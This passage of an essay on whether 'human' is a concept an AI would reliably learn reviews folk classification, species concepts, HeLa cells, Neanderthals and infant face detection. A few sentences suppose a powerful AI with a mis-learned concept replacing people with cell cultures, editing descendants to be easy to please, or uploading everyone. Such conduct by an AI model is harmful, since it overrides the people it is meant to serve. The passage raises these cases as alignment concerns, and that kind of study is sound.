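Wilson and Kemp (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification*, tested the two explanations against each other using bird names in Anindilyakwa, Tlingit (from Alaska) and Zapotec (from Mexico). In each language, at least 70% of the basic categories matched a scientific group exactly. For every pair of birds, they then tested what best predicted whether the two shared a name: a 1974 checklist based mainly on visible form and behavior, its 2023 edition, or family trees that reflect evolutionary descent. The 1974 checklist did best in all three languages, so the folk categories matched biologists' classifications less well as those classifications came closer to birds' evolutionary history.

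Adding the birds' physical proportions improved the predictions further. The little eagle and the whistling kite are in different families in the 1974 checklist but share a name in Anindilyakwa. Based on the checklist alone, the predicted chance that they would share a name was 39%, and adding body measurements raised it to 66%. An expanded version of *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* reports the same pattern in seven languages.

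Wilson and Kemp conclude that the human observer explains the agreement better than the world does. Their evidence seems to support a narrower claim, that everyday categories follow visible form more closely than ancestry. They had no direct measure of how similar birds look to people, so they used eleven measurements of mass, beak, leg, wing and tail. Those are facts about birds, available to any learner that can see them. An AI trained on photographs might well put the little eagle with the kite, while one trained only on genomes would have no reason to.

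Everyday categories sometimes match ancestry. The Iban people of Borneo have long distinguished two kinds of Marang tree that botanists treated as one species until a recent genetic study separated them.

*Folk biology and the anthropology of science* (Atran 1998) gives a further argument for a specifically human contribution, based on an experiment with 12 Itza' and 21 people raised in Michigan. They answered more than fifty questions like "If all black vultures can catch a certain disease, can all other vultures, or all other birds?" Both groups readily extended a disease up to the level of vulture or oak, and became much less confident beyond it. Yet Americans can rarely tell kinds at that level apart. On a nature walk in a related study, American students called 75% of the tree species simply "tree". Atran concludes that people are born expecting nature to come in species-like kinds,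 each with a hidden essence that makes its members what they are.

A simpler explanation is that Americans, who hear about oaks and elms all their lives, could learn from talk alone that these are the kinds that matter. Atran accepts that talk plays a part but thinks people learn from it only because their minds are prepared to. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because all its participants were human.

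### Soils, colors and the meanings of words

Plants and animals may be unusually easy to agree on. Boster contrasts them with soils, whose texture and color vary gradually and almost independently. Nobody has names for all the combinations. The K'ekchi Maya corn farmers he worked with mostly used two categories, "good earth" and "bad earth", meaning good or bad for corn. A farmer who grew something else might draw the line elsewhere without being wrong about the soil. "A good life" may be closer to "good earth" than to "jaguar", because health, money and friendship also vary by degrees and come in many combinations.

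Colors also shade into one another, but languages divide them in similar ways. When Berlin and Paul Kay compared 20 languages in the 1960s, speakers disagreed considerably about where one color ended and the next began, but agreed much more on the best example of each. A later survey of 111 languages found more variation but still a common pattern. Researchers once thought they could explain the pattern by the way the visual system pairs red with green and yellow with blue, but the system's actual axes turned out not to line up with those colors. Boster calls the agreement mysterious. It is a reason not to assume that any capable learner would share every concept humans share, since a learner with different eyes might have no use for our reds and yellows.

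With "human" and "person" too, agreement on the best examples leaves room for a lot of disagreement at the boundaries, where extreme optimization would tend to take an AI.

In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* (2026), Fu, Chu and colleagues looked at vocabulary as a whole, studying 1,016 concepts in 53 languages. They used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes for each word from the words that appear near it in text. For each concept, they measured how close its word was to sets of words representing 13 dimensions that brain research has linked to particular brain systems. The dimensions include color, taste, sound, number, emotion, thought and social life.

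Measured this way, the same concepts had fairly similar profiles in different languages, with an average correlation of about 0.56. The correlation was only about 0.40 when concepts were compared against each language's entire vocabulary. Languages therefore seem more alike in how a word relates to things like color or feeling than in all of the word's associations. For example, a rose suggests romance in only some languages. Climate accounted for some of the remaining differences, even after the researchers allowed for geography, culture and the history of the languages.

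Emotion, thought and social life are among the shared dimensions, which is encouraging because "person" and "wellbeing" draw on all three. But Fu and colleagues chose the 13 dimensions because human brains have systems for them, so the dimensions' success is weak evidence of what a mind without such a brain would find natural.

### Whether humans are animals

People who agree on which creatures are human can still disagree about where humans belong among living things. Susan Carey's experiments in the Boston area suggested that young children understand animals by analogy with people. When the children were told that humans have some unfamiliar substance inside them, they readily assumed that other animals had it too. They were less willing to reason from animals to humans. They even thought bugs more likely to share a property with humans than with bees. Carey concluded that children come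 to see humans as one animal among many only after a deep change in their thinking, sometime between the ages of seven and ten.

Atran, Medin and colleagues (2001), in *Folkbiology Doesn't Come from Folkpsychology*, suspected that the children didn't know many animals. They ran a similar test with more than ninety Yukatek Maya children in rural Mexico, aged four to seven, and 24 adults. In one round, an experimenter showed them a picture of a dog, explained that dogs have "andro" inside them, and asked whether a deer, a turtle, a tree, a person or a bicycle had it too. Other rounds started from a human, a bee or a peccary (a wild relative of the pig).

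The Maya children did not treat humans as the model for other animals. Across all ages, participants extended a property from dogs to other mammals 95% of the time, but from humans to other mammals only 57%. Familiarity with an animal also affected the answers. The youngest girls, who seldom went into the forest, reasoned less confidently from peccaries than boys of the same age did. Among adults, only the men thought of dogs as hunting companions, and 71% of their answers extended a property from dogs to humans, against 25% of the women's.

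Atran and colleagues report later work comparing children in the United States. City children showed Carey's pattern. Menominee children, whose people have clans named for animals, treated humans as one animal among others. Rural Wisconsin children from the majority culture knew a lot about animals but were reluctant to extend animal properties to people, explaining that "humans are not animals". Experience with nature therefore can't fully explain the differences, because the Menominee and majority-culture children lived near each other.

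These results fit poorly with the claim in Atran's own 2002 chapter that biology students must learn to suppress a universal tendency to see humans as inherently different from other animals. The Menominee children showed little sign of that tendency. The Yukatek results are more mixed, since older children and adults extended properties from dogs and peccaries to other mammals more readily than to humans. Medin and Atran later wrote that ideas about humans as a biological kind vary widely with culture and experience, which fits the evidence better.

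City children probably reason about other animals by comparing them to humans because humans are the animal they know best. A language model's training text similarly contains far more about people than about bees. The model may tend to interpret other creatures, and perhaps other AI systems, by comparing them to people, and any care it has could depend on how closely they resemble people.

The disagreement about whether humans are animals also affects what care for a wider category would cover. A Menominee child would take a rule to protect animals to include people, while a child who thinks humans are not animals would take it to leave them out. Speakers of Chuukese, in Micronesia, have a word, *māɾ*, for land and air creatures other than humans. An AI that learned to care about *māɾ* would have learned a concept that people use, but its care would exclude people.

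## HeLa cells, Neanderthals and the boundaries of the human species

People agree about which creatures are human even when they disagree about whether humans are animals. Agreeing is easier now that the other human species are extinct. A traveler crossing Asia 100,000 years ago could have met several kinds of human and would have had more trouble saying who counted as human.

If "human being" is a natural kind in the way that gold is, there is a fact about which of those creatures were human, and a capable AI could discover it. But biologists disagree about what a species is, and offer more than twenty definitions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*. Some philosophers expect one of these to turn out correct. Pluralists think that evolution divides living things in several ways at once and that several definitions are correct.

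### Were Neanderthals human?

The best-known definitions treat a species as a group whose members can breed with each other and have fertile offspring (the *biological species concept*), a group with a unique ancestry (the *phylogenetic* concept), or a group with its own niche, meaning its own way of living in an environment (the *ecological* concept).

Neanderthals look like members of our species by the interbreeding test. The geneticist David Reich explains in an interview, *Why do so many people have Neanderthal DNA?* (Boles, 2026), that modern humans spreading out of Africa mixed with Neanderthals in the Middle East. Neanderthal DNA makes up about 2% of the genome of most people without recent African ancestry. One person who lived in Romania about 40,000 years ago had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to six generations back. Neanderthals also mixed with the Denisovans, a related group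 that lived in Asia. A girl found in a Siberian cave had one Neanderthal parent and one Denisovan parent.

Supporters of the interbreeding definition can still classify Neanderthals and modern humans as separate species. Polar bears and brown bears sometimes have fertile offspring, yet zoologists treat them as two species because they mostly stay separate. Some long stretches of living people's DNA contain almost nothing from Neanderthals or Denisovans, possibly because people who inherited archaic DNA there had fewer surviving children. That would mean modern and archaic humans were only partly compatible.

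Classifying by descent leads to a different answer. The Neanderthal branch split from ours more than 500,000 years ago, while most of the DNA of people alive today traces back to common ancestors who lived 100,000 to 200,000 years ago. That makes Neanderthals a separate branch, but the two groups later interbred. Reich compares human ancestry to a braid and says that no "pure" ancestral population ever existed.

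Humans may also descend from groups that no one has identified. *Everyone alive may carry DNA from a 'ghost lineage' of human ancestors*, by Krywko, describes an analysis of 503 present-day genomes that Yulin Zhang, Arjun Biddanda and colleagues published in July 2026. Each short stretch of DNA has its own family tree, and a stretch inherited from a long-separated group shows up as an unusually long branch. In people outside Africa, about 2% of the genome came from archaic groups, but only about half of that matched known Neanderthal DNA, which is less than Reich's figure. In every population they examined, between 0.5% and 1% of the genome matched nothing that anyone has sequenced. One outside expert warned that any such method produces some false positives. If the result holds up, everyone alive descends partly from a group that would count as another species under a strict phylogenetic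 definition.

Geneticists find the same mixing among the archaic groups. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains* describes how they date it. Each generation reshuffles DNA and breaks inherited segments into shorter pieces, so shorter Denisovan segments in a Neanderthal indicate that the groups mixed longer before that individual lived.

The ecological definition does little to settle the boundaries of the human species. Neanderthals hunted large animals and used fire and stone tools, much like the modern humans who replaced them. Denisovans are harder to place because they have left few fossils. Kreier (2026), in *Newfound fossils are spilling Denisovan secrets*, reports teeth and bone fragments from a Chinese cave that also held stone tools and animal bones, the kind of evidence needed to work out a niche. But Denisovans lived both on the cold Tibetan Plateau and in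 tropical Laos, and a group that can live almost anywhere, as we can, has no narrow niche to define it.

Researchers are still unsure how many groups of ancient humans there were. Four teeth from two caves in Guangxi, in southern China, seem to come from two different groups. Those from Longchuan Cave are 43,000 to 105,000 years old and belonged to Denisovans, according to Xinhua's *Fossils extend Denisovan range into subtropical south China, reveal unknown human lineage* (2026). Those from Chuanshan Cave are at least 101,000 years old and match no known group in East Asia. The evidence comes from the shape of the teeth and from proteins in the enamel, which last longer than DNA but reveal less about ancestry. Cassella notes in *Ancient Fossils Reveal a Mysterious Human Lineage in Southern China* (2026) that some researchers recently thought they had found a separate "large-headed" people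 in the region, until proteins from those fossils showed that these people were probably Denisovans too.

Reich counts Neanderthals and Denisovans as humans and calls our own group "modern humans". An AI that learned the word "human" from him would have a wider concept than one that learned it from medical textbooks. The difference has no practical effect now, because both groups are extinct. If the girl from the Siberian cave were alive, few people would need biologists to agree on a definition to decide whether it was wrong to hurt her.

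### A kind or a family

In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an *individual*, with organisms as its parts, rather than a kind of thing. Copper is a kind, because any atom with the right number of protons is copper, even in another galaxy. Hull argued that a species cannot work like this because species evolve. Natural selection makes a rare trait common only if parents pass it to their offspring, so the generations of an evolving species must be physically connected. A species therefore exists in a particular place, with a beginning and an end, like a single animal.

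On this view, belonging to a species is like belonging to a family. A boy's best friend may look exactly like him and still not be his brother. A creature on a distant planet that happened to evolve our exact DNA would not be human, but a baby born unable ever to reason or speak is fully human. No trait is essential, and evolution gives reasons not to expect one, since mutation or chance can remove a trait from some members of a species and related species often share traits.

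In *On Human Nature* (1986), Hull argued that if all humans now share some set of traits, that is largely an accident of evolution, so anyone who bases ethics on human nature is basing it on an accident. He may be right, but people can care about the results of accidents, just as parents love their children for reasons other than the children forming a natural kind.

Care for the human species as Hull understood it would give an AI no reason to replace people with better-behaved replicas built from scratch, because the replicas would not belong to the human lineage. But it would not stop the AI from editing people's descendants until they were easy to please, since edited descendants would still belong to that lineage.

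Hull's view may be less popular among biologists than philosophers have assumed. In a survey of 193 biologists, under 3% held it. Devitt (2021) cites this survey in *Defending Intrinsic Biological Essentialism* against a claim that most biologists and philosophers favor the view.

The philosopher Richard Boyd replied that species are natural kinds, but of a looser sort than copper. In his theory of *homeostatic property clusters*, members of a kind share many features, though no single feature is required of every member. The features occur together reliably enough to support predictions. Knowing only that Lizzy is a dog, we can infer that she probably has four legs. The theory also requires causes that keep the features together. In a species, these include interbreeding, a shared way of developing from an egg, and similar environmental pressures. Humans usually walk on two legs, talk and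 spend many years as children because they inherit similar genes and grow up in similar ways.

Boyd's account of species comes closest to explaining why "human" would be a natural abstraction. The theory of folk species that Ludwig adopted from Slater also relies on features that predict one another, but Boyd adds that common causes keep these features together.

One objection to Boyd is that species have stable differences as well as similarities. Men and women differ, and a caterpillar has little in common with the butterfly it becomes. A more serious objection is that Boyd made similarity the final test of membership, while taxonomists give priority to descent. Because his theory treats shared ancestry as one cause of similarity, the two tests rarely give different results for real animals. They do for the creature on the distant planet, which Boyd could count as human and Hull could not.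 Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, accept that Boyd's theory is becoming the standard view of natural kinds, but object that it leaves out many of the kinds scientists use. Ramsey, in *Human Nature*, gives a related reply to Hull's conclusion about ethics, defending a human nature made of clusters of traits, with no essence.

Michael Devitt goes further and defends essences. He accepts that history is part of what makes an animal a tiger, but he thinks the rest is internal and mostly genetic. Biologists explain an animal's stripes by saying it is a tiger, and Devitt argues that this explains something only if part of being a tiger is having the internal properties that produce stripes. He also points to how biologists correct their classifications. In 2001, for example, researchers argued for splitting African elephants into two species, largely because the forest and savannah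 populations differed so much genetically.

The elephant example gives Devitt less support than he needs. Genes are also the best record of how long two populations have been apart, so Hull could have made the same correction for his own reasons. The stripes are also a problem, because the mechanism that produces them in zebras also works in cats, and some zebras lack it, so it cannot be what makes an animal a zebra.

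Devitt's other defense is that his critics confuse two questions: what makes a group a species rather than, say, a genus, and what makes an animal a member of that group. He argues that the usual species concepts answer only the first. The philosopher Samir Okasha argues, in a talk summarized in the University of Oslo's *Does the anti-essentialist consensus in philosophy of biology rest on a mistake?*, that the logical relation between the questions defeats Devitt's claim. The two do seem hard to separate. If a species is a group that interbreeds, an animal presumably belongs to it by being part of that breeding group.

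"Human being" is therefore a good kind in Boyd's looser sense, but probably not a natural kind in the way gold is. The rival theories agree about practically everyone now alive. That agreement is most of what is needed for a shared concept, but it leaves open whether people matter because of the same thing that makes them human.

### Where descent and concern come apart

Biologists can determine whether something has human ancestors, and usually whether it is an organism, a living thing whose parts work together to keep the whole going. But people who care about humans mostly want to know whether something is *someone*, with a life that can go well or badly. Philosophers disagree about the criteria for being someone, but even rough criteria are enough to distinguish the cases below.

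| Case | Of human descent? | An organism? | Someone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living Neanderthal | From a branch that partly rejoined ours | Yes | Yes |
| HeLa cells | Yes | Perhaps, as microbes | No |
| Early embryo | Yes | Usually counted as one | Disputed |
| Stem-cell embryo model | Yes, but without egg or sperm | Unclear | Disputed |
| Brain organoid | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Body after brain death | Yes | Disputed | No longer, on most views |
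| Brain emulation | Only as a copy | No | Possibly |

HeLa cells come from a tumor that killed Henrietta Lacks, a young mother from Baltimore, in 1951. Doctors took a sample without her knowledge, and the cells have multiplied in laboratories around the world ever since. They are so hardy that a few spilled cells can take over another culture, and some researchers who thought they were studying liver cells were studying HeLa cells instead.

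In 1991, the biologists Leigh Van Valen and Virginia Maiorana proposed that HeLa cells were a new species, which they named *Helacyton gartleri*. According to Discover's *No Longer Human*, they argued that the cells do not breed with people, live in a completely different niche, and evolve separately from us. Van Valen thought nobody would question the cells' status if they had not come from human tissue. Richard Strathmann independently made a similar argument, and thought many other cancer cell lines had also gone from being part of an animal to living as single cells.

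Critics objected that we can learn little about evolution in nature from evolution in a petri dish. Van Valen answered that corn, like HeLa cells, cannot survive without people and is still a species. That is a fair answer, but he could not say which larger group the species belonged to, since a HeLa cell is hardly a primate and yet descends from one. Few biologists have adopted the name. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Biological Essentialism*, Devitt's theory covers only non-microbial species, so it does not help if HeLa cells are microbes.

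However HeLa cells should be classified, a genetic test would identify them as human, although they have many more chromosomes than ordinary human cells. Having a human genome is therefore not enough to make something a human being. An AI that cared about living human DNA could satisfy that care with tanks of cultured cells and no people. In this case, people care about Lacks herself and her family. In 2013, her relatives and the US National Institutes of Health agreed to limit access to the HeLa genome because it reveals information about her living descendants.

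The biology of human embryos is fairly clear. An embryo has human parents, and most biologists would call it an organism, although for about two weeks it can still split into twins. If it does, it is hard to say which twin, if either, was there before. People who agree on all these facts still disagree about whether it is wrong to destroy an embryo.

Stem-cell embryo models also make the biology less clear. Researchers grow them without egg or sperm, and the most detailed ones resemble an embryo about two weeks old. Boyd's test leaves room for doubt because a model has many of an embryo's features but lacks some of their usual causes, and Hull's does because the model descends from a human cell donor but has no parents in the ordinary sense. If one ever grew into a child, hardly anyone would deny that the child was human, which suggests that our everyday concept does not require fertilization.

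A brain organoid is a clump of brain tissue, also grown from human stem cells. Its neurons send signals to each other, but it has no body and cannot keep itself alive, so, like a piece of liver, it is not an organism. Today's organoids are tiny and simple, and there is little reason to think they feel anything. A much larger one with senses might feel something, and its moral claim on us would then not depend on being an organism.

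In brain death, the brain has permanently stopped working while a ventilator keeps oxygen flowing to the body. The heart still beats, wounds heal, and some pregnant women's bodies have carried a fetus for weeks until doctors could deliver it. Critics of defining death this way say that only a living organism does these things, while defenders say that the organism has died and machines are preserving its parts. Both sides can agree that the patient will never wake up. Families still care how a hospital treats the body because of who the patient was.

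A brain emulation, which nobody has yet made, would be a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and talk as that person did. It would have no cells and no place in Hull's lineage, but it might well be someone, whereas a HeLa cell is living and descended from a human but is not someone. An AI that cared about *Homo sapiens* as a biological species would have more reason to protect HeLa cells than the emulation, while one that cared about anyone with a human mind might upload the whole population and believe it had harmed nobody.

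### Billions of clear cases

The roughly eight billion people alive today have human ancestors, are organisms and are someone, and almost none of them is a hard case. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, quoted in Evolving Thoughts, observed that two groups can differ in important ways even if nobody can say where one ends and the other begins. Surgeons, for example, know that their patients are human without needing a theory of embryos.

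This is a good reply to the objection that vague edges make a concept useless, but it helps with inherited care only if the hard cases stay rare. They are rare today because Neanderthals died out and nobody can yet grow a person from an embryo model or copy a brain. A powerful AI could make them common, and it might have a reason to if it were searching for outcomes that scored highest on its own idea of "human".

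The clear cases also reveal little about which concept an AI has learned. Suppose one system tracks human DNA, another tracks descent from human parents and a third tracks beings with human minds. All three will give the same answers about ordinary people and animals, and training that rewards kindness to ordinary people will reward all three equally. Only cases like HeLa cells and brain emulations would distinguish them.

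A language model is also trained on text about unusual cases, so it can learn that people don't mourn a discarded dish of HeLa cells but that families do mourn a patient after brain death. The text about embryos is divided, with millions of people on each side.

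## Face and animacy detection in newborns, face-deprived monkeys and neural networks

Unlike a language model, a newborn baby cannot read what people have written about who counts as human, so psychologists have studied how early babies pick people out from everything else they see. If babies do this almost at once, it might be because people are an easy category for any learner to find, or because evolution gave babies a head start. Experiments on monkeys raised without seeing faces, and on neural networks, which never evolved, help separate these explanations.

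### Newborns and face-like patterns

*Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants* (Goren, Sarty and Wu, 1975) reports an experiment on 40 babies with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads more to follow a moving drawing of a face than to follow a blank outline or either of two drawings with scrambled features. The delivery staff wore masks, so the babies had not yet seen a whole face.

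Morton and Johnson write in *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (1991) that psychologists largely ignored this result for over a decade. Other experiments had found that babies prefer a face to a scrambled face at two months but not at one month, which suggested that they learn the preference gradually. Nobody could easily explain why an ability would be present at birth, disappear by one month and return at two.

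Morton, Johnson and their colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 newborns, on average 37 minutes old. The experimenter shuffled the drawings and saw only their backs, so she could not know which one a baby was following. The babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees on average, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank outline through 21. Most of the effect therefore came from having any pattern inside the outline, and arranging the features as a face added a modest amount.

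Other attempts gave mixed results. In 1983, Maurer and Young found that newborns' eyes followed a face farther than a badly scrambled one but no farther than a slightly scrambled one. In *Newborns' preference for faces* (2002), Turati and colleagues mention a later failure to replicate the effect but judge that most of the literature supports it.

To explain the gap at one month, Morton and Johnson compared two ways of testing babies. In one, the baby had to keep turning to hold a picture in view. In the other, the baby faced a still picture, and the researchers timed how long the baby looked at it.

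| Age | Turning to follow a face | Looking straight at a still face |
|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | Farther than a scrambled face | No test |
| 5 weeks | Farther than the other patterns | No preference |
| 10 weeks | No preference | Longer than the other patterns |
| 19 weeks | No preference | Shorter than the other patterns |

The two tests gave nearly opposite results, so Morton and Johnson proposed that babies have two separate mechanisms. They called the inborn one CONSPEC, from "conspecific", a member of one's own species. It makes a baby turn toward anything face-like at the edge of its vision, and it probably depends on older parts of the brain beneath the cortex. The other, CONLERN, gradually learns what faces look like. It may just be ordinary visual learning, which gets plenty of practice on faces because CONSPEC keeps turning the baby toward them. In the second month the cortex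 takes over and CONSPEC fades. By 19 weeks babies know faces well enough to find a still drawing of one dull, but they prefer the face again when its features move.

### What the newborn's template contains

Morton and Johnson suggested that CONSPEC needs only three dark blobs, placed where two eyes and a mouth would be. They and their colleagues tested this on 41 newborns between 15 and 69 minutes old. The babies' eyes followed a detailed face farther than a scrambled face or three squares arranged like an upside-down face. But they did not follow the detailed face reliably farther than three squares arranged like an upright face. In a later test with one-day-old babies, the upright squares did slightly better than the detailed face, though the difference could have been due to chance.

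This makes the newborn's template a proxy for people. It works because most things near a newborn that have two dark spots above a third are its caregivers' faces. Morton and Johnson also made a checkerboard to suit the limits of newborn eyesight, and babies turned toward it far more than toward the face, so a baby surrounded by such checkerboards might learn a lot about them.

Some researchers think even three blobs is too specific, and that newborns may simply like large, high-contrast patterns, including faces. Kleiner tested this in 1987 on 48 babies who were less than two days old on average. She mathematically separated how much contrast a picture has at each level of detail from where that contrast falls, then made a hybrid with the contrast of a face and the arrangement of a lattice. A baby that responded only to the amount of contrast would look at the hybrid and the face equally,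 but the babies spent 69% of their looking time on the face. Morton and Johnson took this as evidence that newborns know something about the layout of a face, although Kleiner did not draw that conclusion.

Turati and colleagues found that the important part of the layout is having more features in the upper half. *Face Processing in Early Development*, a 2022 review, describes evidence that newborns prefer top-heavy patterns whether or not they look like faces. By three months, the preference for top-heavy shapes has gone and babies prefer only faces, according to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*. Slater (2002), however, argues in *Visual perception in the newborn infant* that newborns have a much more detailed representation than three dots, citing in part their preference for attractive faces. Even if Slater is right, newborns could represent how a face looks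 without understanding it, and Morton and Johnson said that newborns need not have any idea what a face means.

The template is not specific to humans either. *Face detection mechanisms*, a 2024 review, reports that newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face also prefer face-like patterns. It suggests that vertebrates may have inherited face detection from a common ancestor. If so, the chick, the tortoise and the baby did not discover the category independently, and their agreement is weak evidence about what an unrelated learner would find.

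An inborn preference can even be evidence that a mind without it would not learn to make the same distinction. Natural selection most favors an inborn response when an animal needs it before there is time to learn, or might never learn it unaided. The newborn results are good evidence that attending to faces helped our ancestors survive, but poor evidence that a mind without those ancestors would single faces out.

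### The way animals move

Babies might also pick out living things by how they move. Researchers test this with point-light displays, in which dots mark the joints of a walking animal and everything else is dark. Adults recognize the animal as soon as the dots start to move.

Simion, Regolin and Bulf (2008), in *A predisposition for biological motion displays in the newborn babies*, showed two-day-old babies displays of a walking hen, an animal none of them could have seen before. The babies spent about two-thirds of their time looking at the hen rather than at randomly moving dots, according to National Geographic's *Newborn babies have a preference for the way living things move*. They also looked longer at an upright hen than at an upside-down one.

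Chicks show a similar preference. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched chicks in darkness and found that they approached dots that moved like a hen, and also dots that moved like a cat, a predator. Simion and colleagues think that babies and chicks share an ancient system for noticing other animals, whatever the species. The category this system detects is much closer to "moving vertebrate" than to "human".

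The evidence that human newborns are sensitive to natural movement is less secure than the evidence that they are sensitive to faces. Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007) showed four-day-old babies a single moving dot and found that they looked longer when its movement was unnatural. They suggested that the unnatural movement surprised the babies, which would still show sensitivity to natural movement. That is possible, but the hypothesis is hard to refute if a preference in either direction counts as support.

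*A Longitudinal Investigation of Preferential Attention to Biological Motion* followed babies from two months to two years. At two months they spent 46.5% of their looking time on an upright moving figure, which is no different from chance. That share rose to 56.4% at three months and 64.1% at two years. An inborn response may fade before learning replaces it, as seems to happen with faces, or the newborn effect may be weaker than it first appeared.

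### One object or two

Attending to people is different from sorting the world into people and other things. A test given to infants later in their first year comes closer to measuring a concept. A toy comes out from one side of a screen and goes back behind it, and then a different toy does the same on the other side. When the screen drops, an infant who has worked out that there were two toys should look longer if only one is there.

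Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' metaphysics*, found that ten-month-olds fail this test if the only clue is that the toys look different or are different kinds of thing. They do use the toys' location and movement, and by twelve months they pass with different kinds of toy. Xu and Carey concluded that younger infants track things using only the general concept of a physical object, a view they called the object-first hypothesis.

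Bonatti, Frot and colleagues (2002) proposed in *The Human First Hypothesis* that infants have a more specific concept. Their ten-month-olds passed when one object was a humanlike doll's head and the other was not humanlike, even when it was doglike. They failed when both were humanlike dolls' heads that differed only in their features. Ten-month-olds apparently infer that there are two objects when a humanlike one and a doglike one appear from behind a screen, but do not infer from two different faces that there are two people.

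This result is some of the best evidence that "human" is an early concept. It also shows that such a concept might do little for inherited care, which has to be directed at particular people. The infants used the category and ignored the differences within it. Infants can tell some people apart, since even newborns tend to prefer their mother's face to a stranger's, but the category alone did not lead these infants to count two heads.

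Later experiments make the human category look less special. *Conceptually Rich, Perceptually Sparse Object Representations* (Kibbe and Leslie, 2019) describes a study by Surian and Caldi in which ten-month-olds passed with one animate and one inanimate object but failed with two animate ones. The useful category there was "animate", although Bonatti and colleagues' result with doglike objects suggests that infants can also use the narrower category "human".

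Lin and colleagues (2024) gave 96 nine-month-olds a similar test with objects that infants of that age normally see as differing only in their features. Infants passed if they had first seen one object among other blocks and the other among cylinders, which gave them a slight hint about categories. Infants seem able to use almost any category they have recently had reason to notice. They may use the category "human" early because they have spent ten months surrounded by people, which would not require an inborn concept.

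### Monkeys that grew up without faces

Nobody can ethically raise a child without faces, but two laboratories have done it with monkeys and reached opposite conclusions.

*Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (Sugita, 2008) describes infant monkeys who were kept from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. When they were later shown photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces, and they could tell human faces apart as well as they could monkey faces. Sugita concluded that some ability to process faces does not depend on experience.

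Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaques by hand, wearing welders' masks to hide their faces. The monkeys had toys and frequent play, and could hear and smell other monkeys. Four others grew up normally. Brain scans of normal monkeys show several face patches, areas that respond more to faces than to other objects and that develop over the first five or six months. In the face-deprived monkeys, those areas responded to faces weakly and inconsistently, or not at all. These monkeys did have areas for hands, bodies and scenes, in roughly the usual locations.

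Arcaro and colleagues also measured where the monkeys looked in 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands. All four normal monkeys looked more at faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at hands. People had fed the deprived monkeys and played with them by hand all their lives. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that monkeys learn to look at faces because faces matter in their daily lives, and that this looking then shapes the brain areas.

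Arcaro and colleagues also dispute Sugita's evidence. His deprived monkeys looked at faces more than at objects on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, while in his normal monkeys it was. A defender of inborn face detection could answer that the preference exists at birth and fades if the animal sees no faces. Arcaro and colleagues reply that such a weak predisposition would be hard to distinguish from learning.

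To preserve the deprivation, they showed their monkeys no pictures of faces before 90 days of age. Human babies stop following faces preferentially by about six weeks, so a similar response in monkeys could have disappeared before testing began. An early response that faded would not support Sugita's finding, because his monkeys were at least six months old. The most likely reading is that monkeys may have a crude early bias toward faces but need to see faces to develop a normal system for recognizing them.

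The experimental results are more consistent on the effects of later experience. Sugita let each monkey see only human faces or only monkey faces for a month. The monkeys soon became good at telling apart faces of the species they had seen, and had great difficulty regaining the ability with the other. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a 2024 review, reports that monkeys prefer faces of whichever species they saw early in life, sometimes over faces of their own kind. The boundary of the learned category therefore depends on which species' faces an animal sees.

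The deprived monkeys' interest in hands suggests another problem for convergence. They dealt with people every day, but the part of a person that stood out to them was a gloved hand, much as an online account might stand out to a language model.

### Face units in untrained networks

Artificial neural networks have no evolutionary history of needing to find their mothers. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) examined an untrained image-recognition network with random connection strengths. Some of its units responded selectively to faces, and these responses were good enough to detect faces in images. In an earlier conference report, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) tested AlexNet, a widely used network, with pictures of faces and 15 other classes of object.

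Face-selective units in an untrained network are weak evidence that faces stand out even to a system with no experience and no evolution. A large network has many thousands of random units, and some will happen to respond to almost any common visual pattern. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* notes that untrained networks also contain units that respond to the number of items in a picture. Researchers find the face units by showing the network pictures that they already know to be faces. Like Wentworth's molecule-level forest, the untrained network contains the information, but nothing uses the category until someone picks out the right units. Evolution also influenced the network indirectly, because its designers modeled its layers on the primate visual system.

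The random units also support only crude distinctions. In *Challenging the Classical View* (2023), researchers attached a trained classifier to an untrained network and tested it on faces from an unfamiliar angle. It identified the right expression about 16% of the time, close to chance, and the right person between 6% and 14% of the time, depending on which layer they used.

A network trained on images without faces is a better comparison with the monkeys. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained AlexNet after removing every image that contained a face. The network showed no significant deficit in categorizing faces or telling them apart. Groups of face-selective units still formed, though they were less specific to faces than those in an ordinary AlexNet. Training on things like chairs, dogs and cars was mostly enough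 for the network to handle faces as well.

That is mildly encouraging for convergence, because it means a general-purpose visual learner starts out close to the category "face". It does not show that the learner would treat faces as more important than other objects. The face-deprived monkeys also had extensive visual experience, and they came to look more at hands than at faces.

Networks do process faces differently from other objects when they are trained specifically on faces. Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained two networks of the same design, one to categorize faces and the other to categorize objects. *A tale of two lexica* recounts that each network did worse on the other's task than the network trained for it. When Dobs and colleagues trained a single network on both tasks, it developed largely separate processing for each. So the brain's separate face areas may be an efficient way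 to handle two different problems, and a learner could develop them without an innate plan.

This fits with Xu and colleagues' result if the two tests used different standards. Features learned from objects may match an ordinary object network on faces but still do much worse than a network that specializes in faces. The need to specialize comes from the task, and in Dobs's experiment people chose the task. A network that never had to tell one person from another would have gained much less from processing faces separately.

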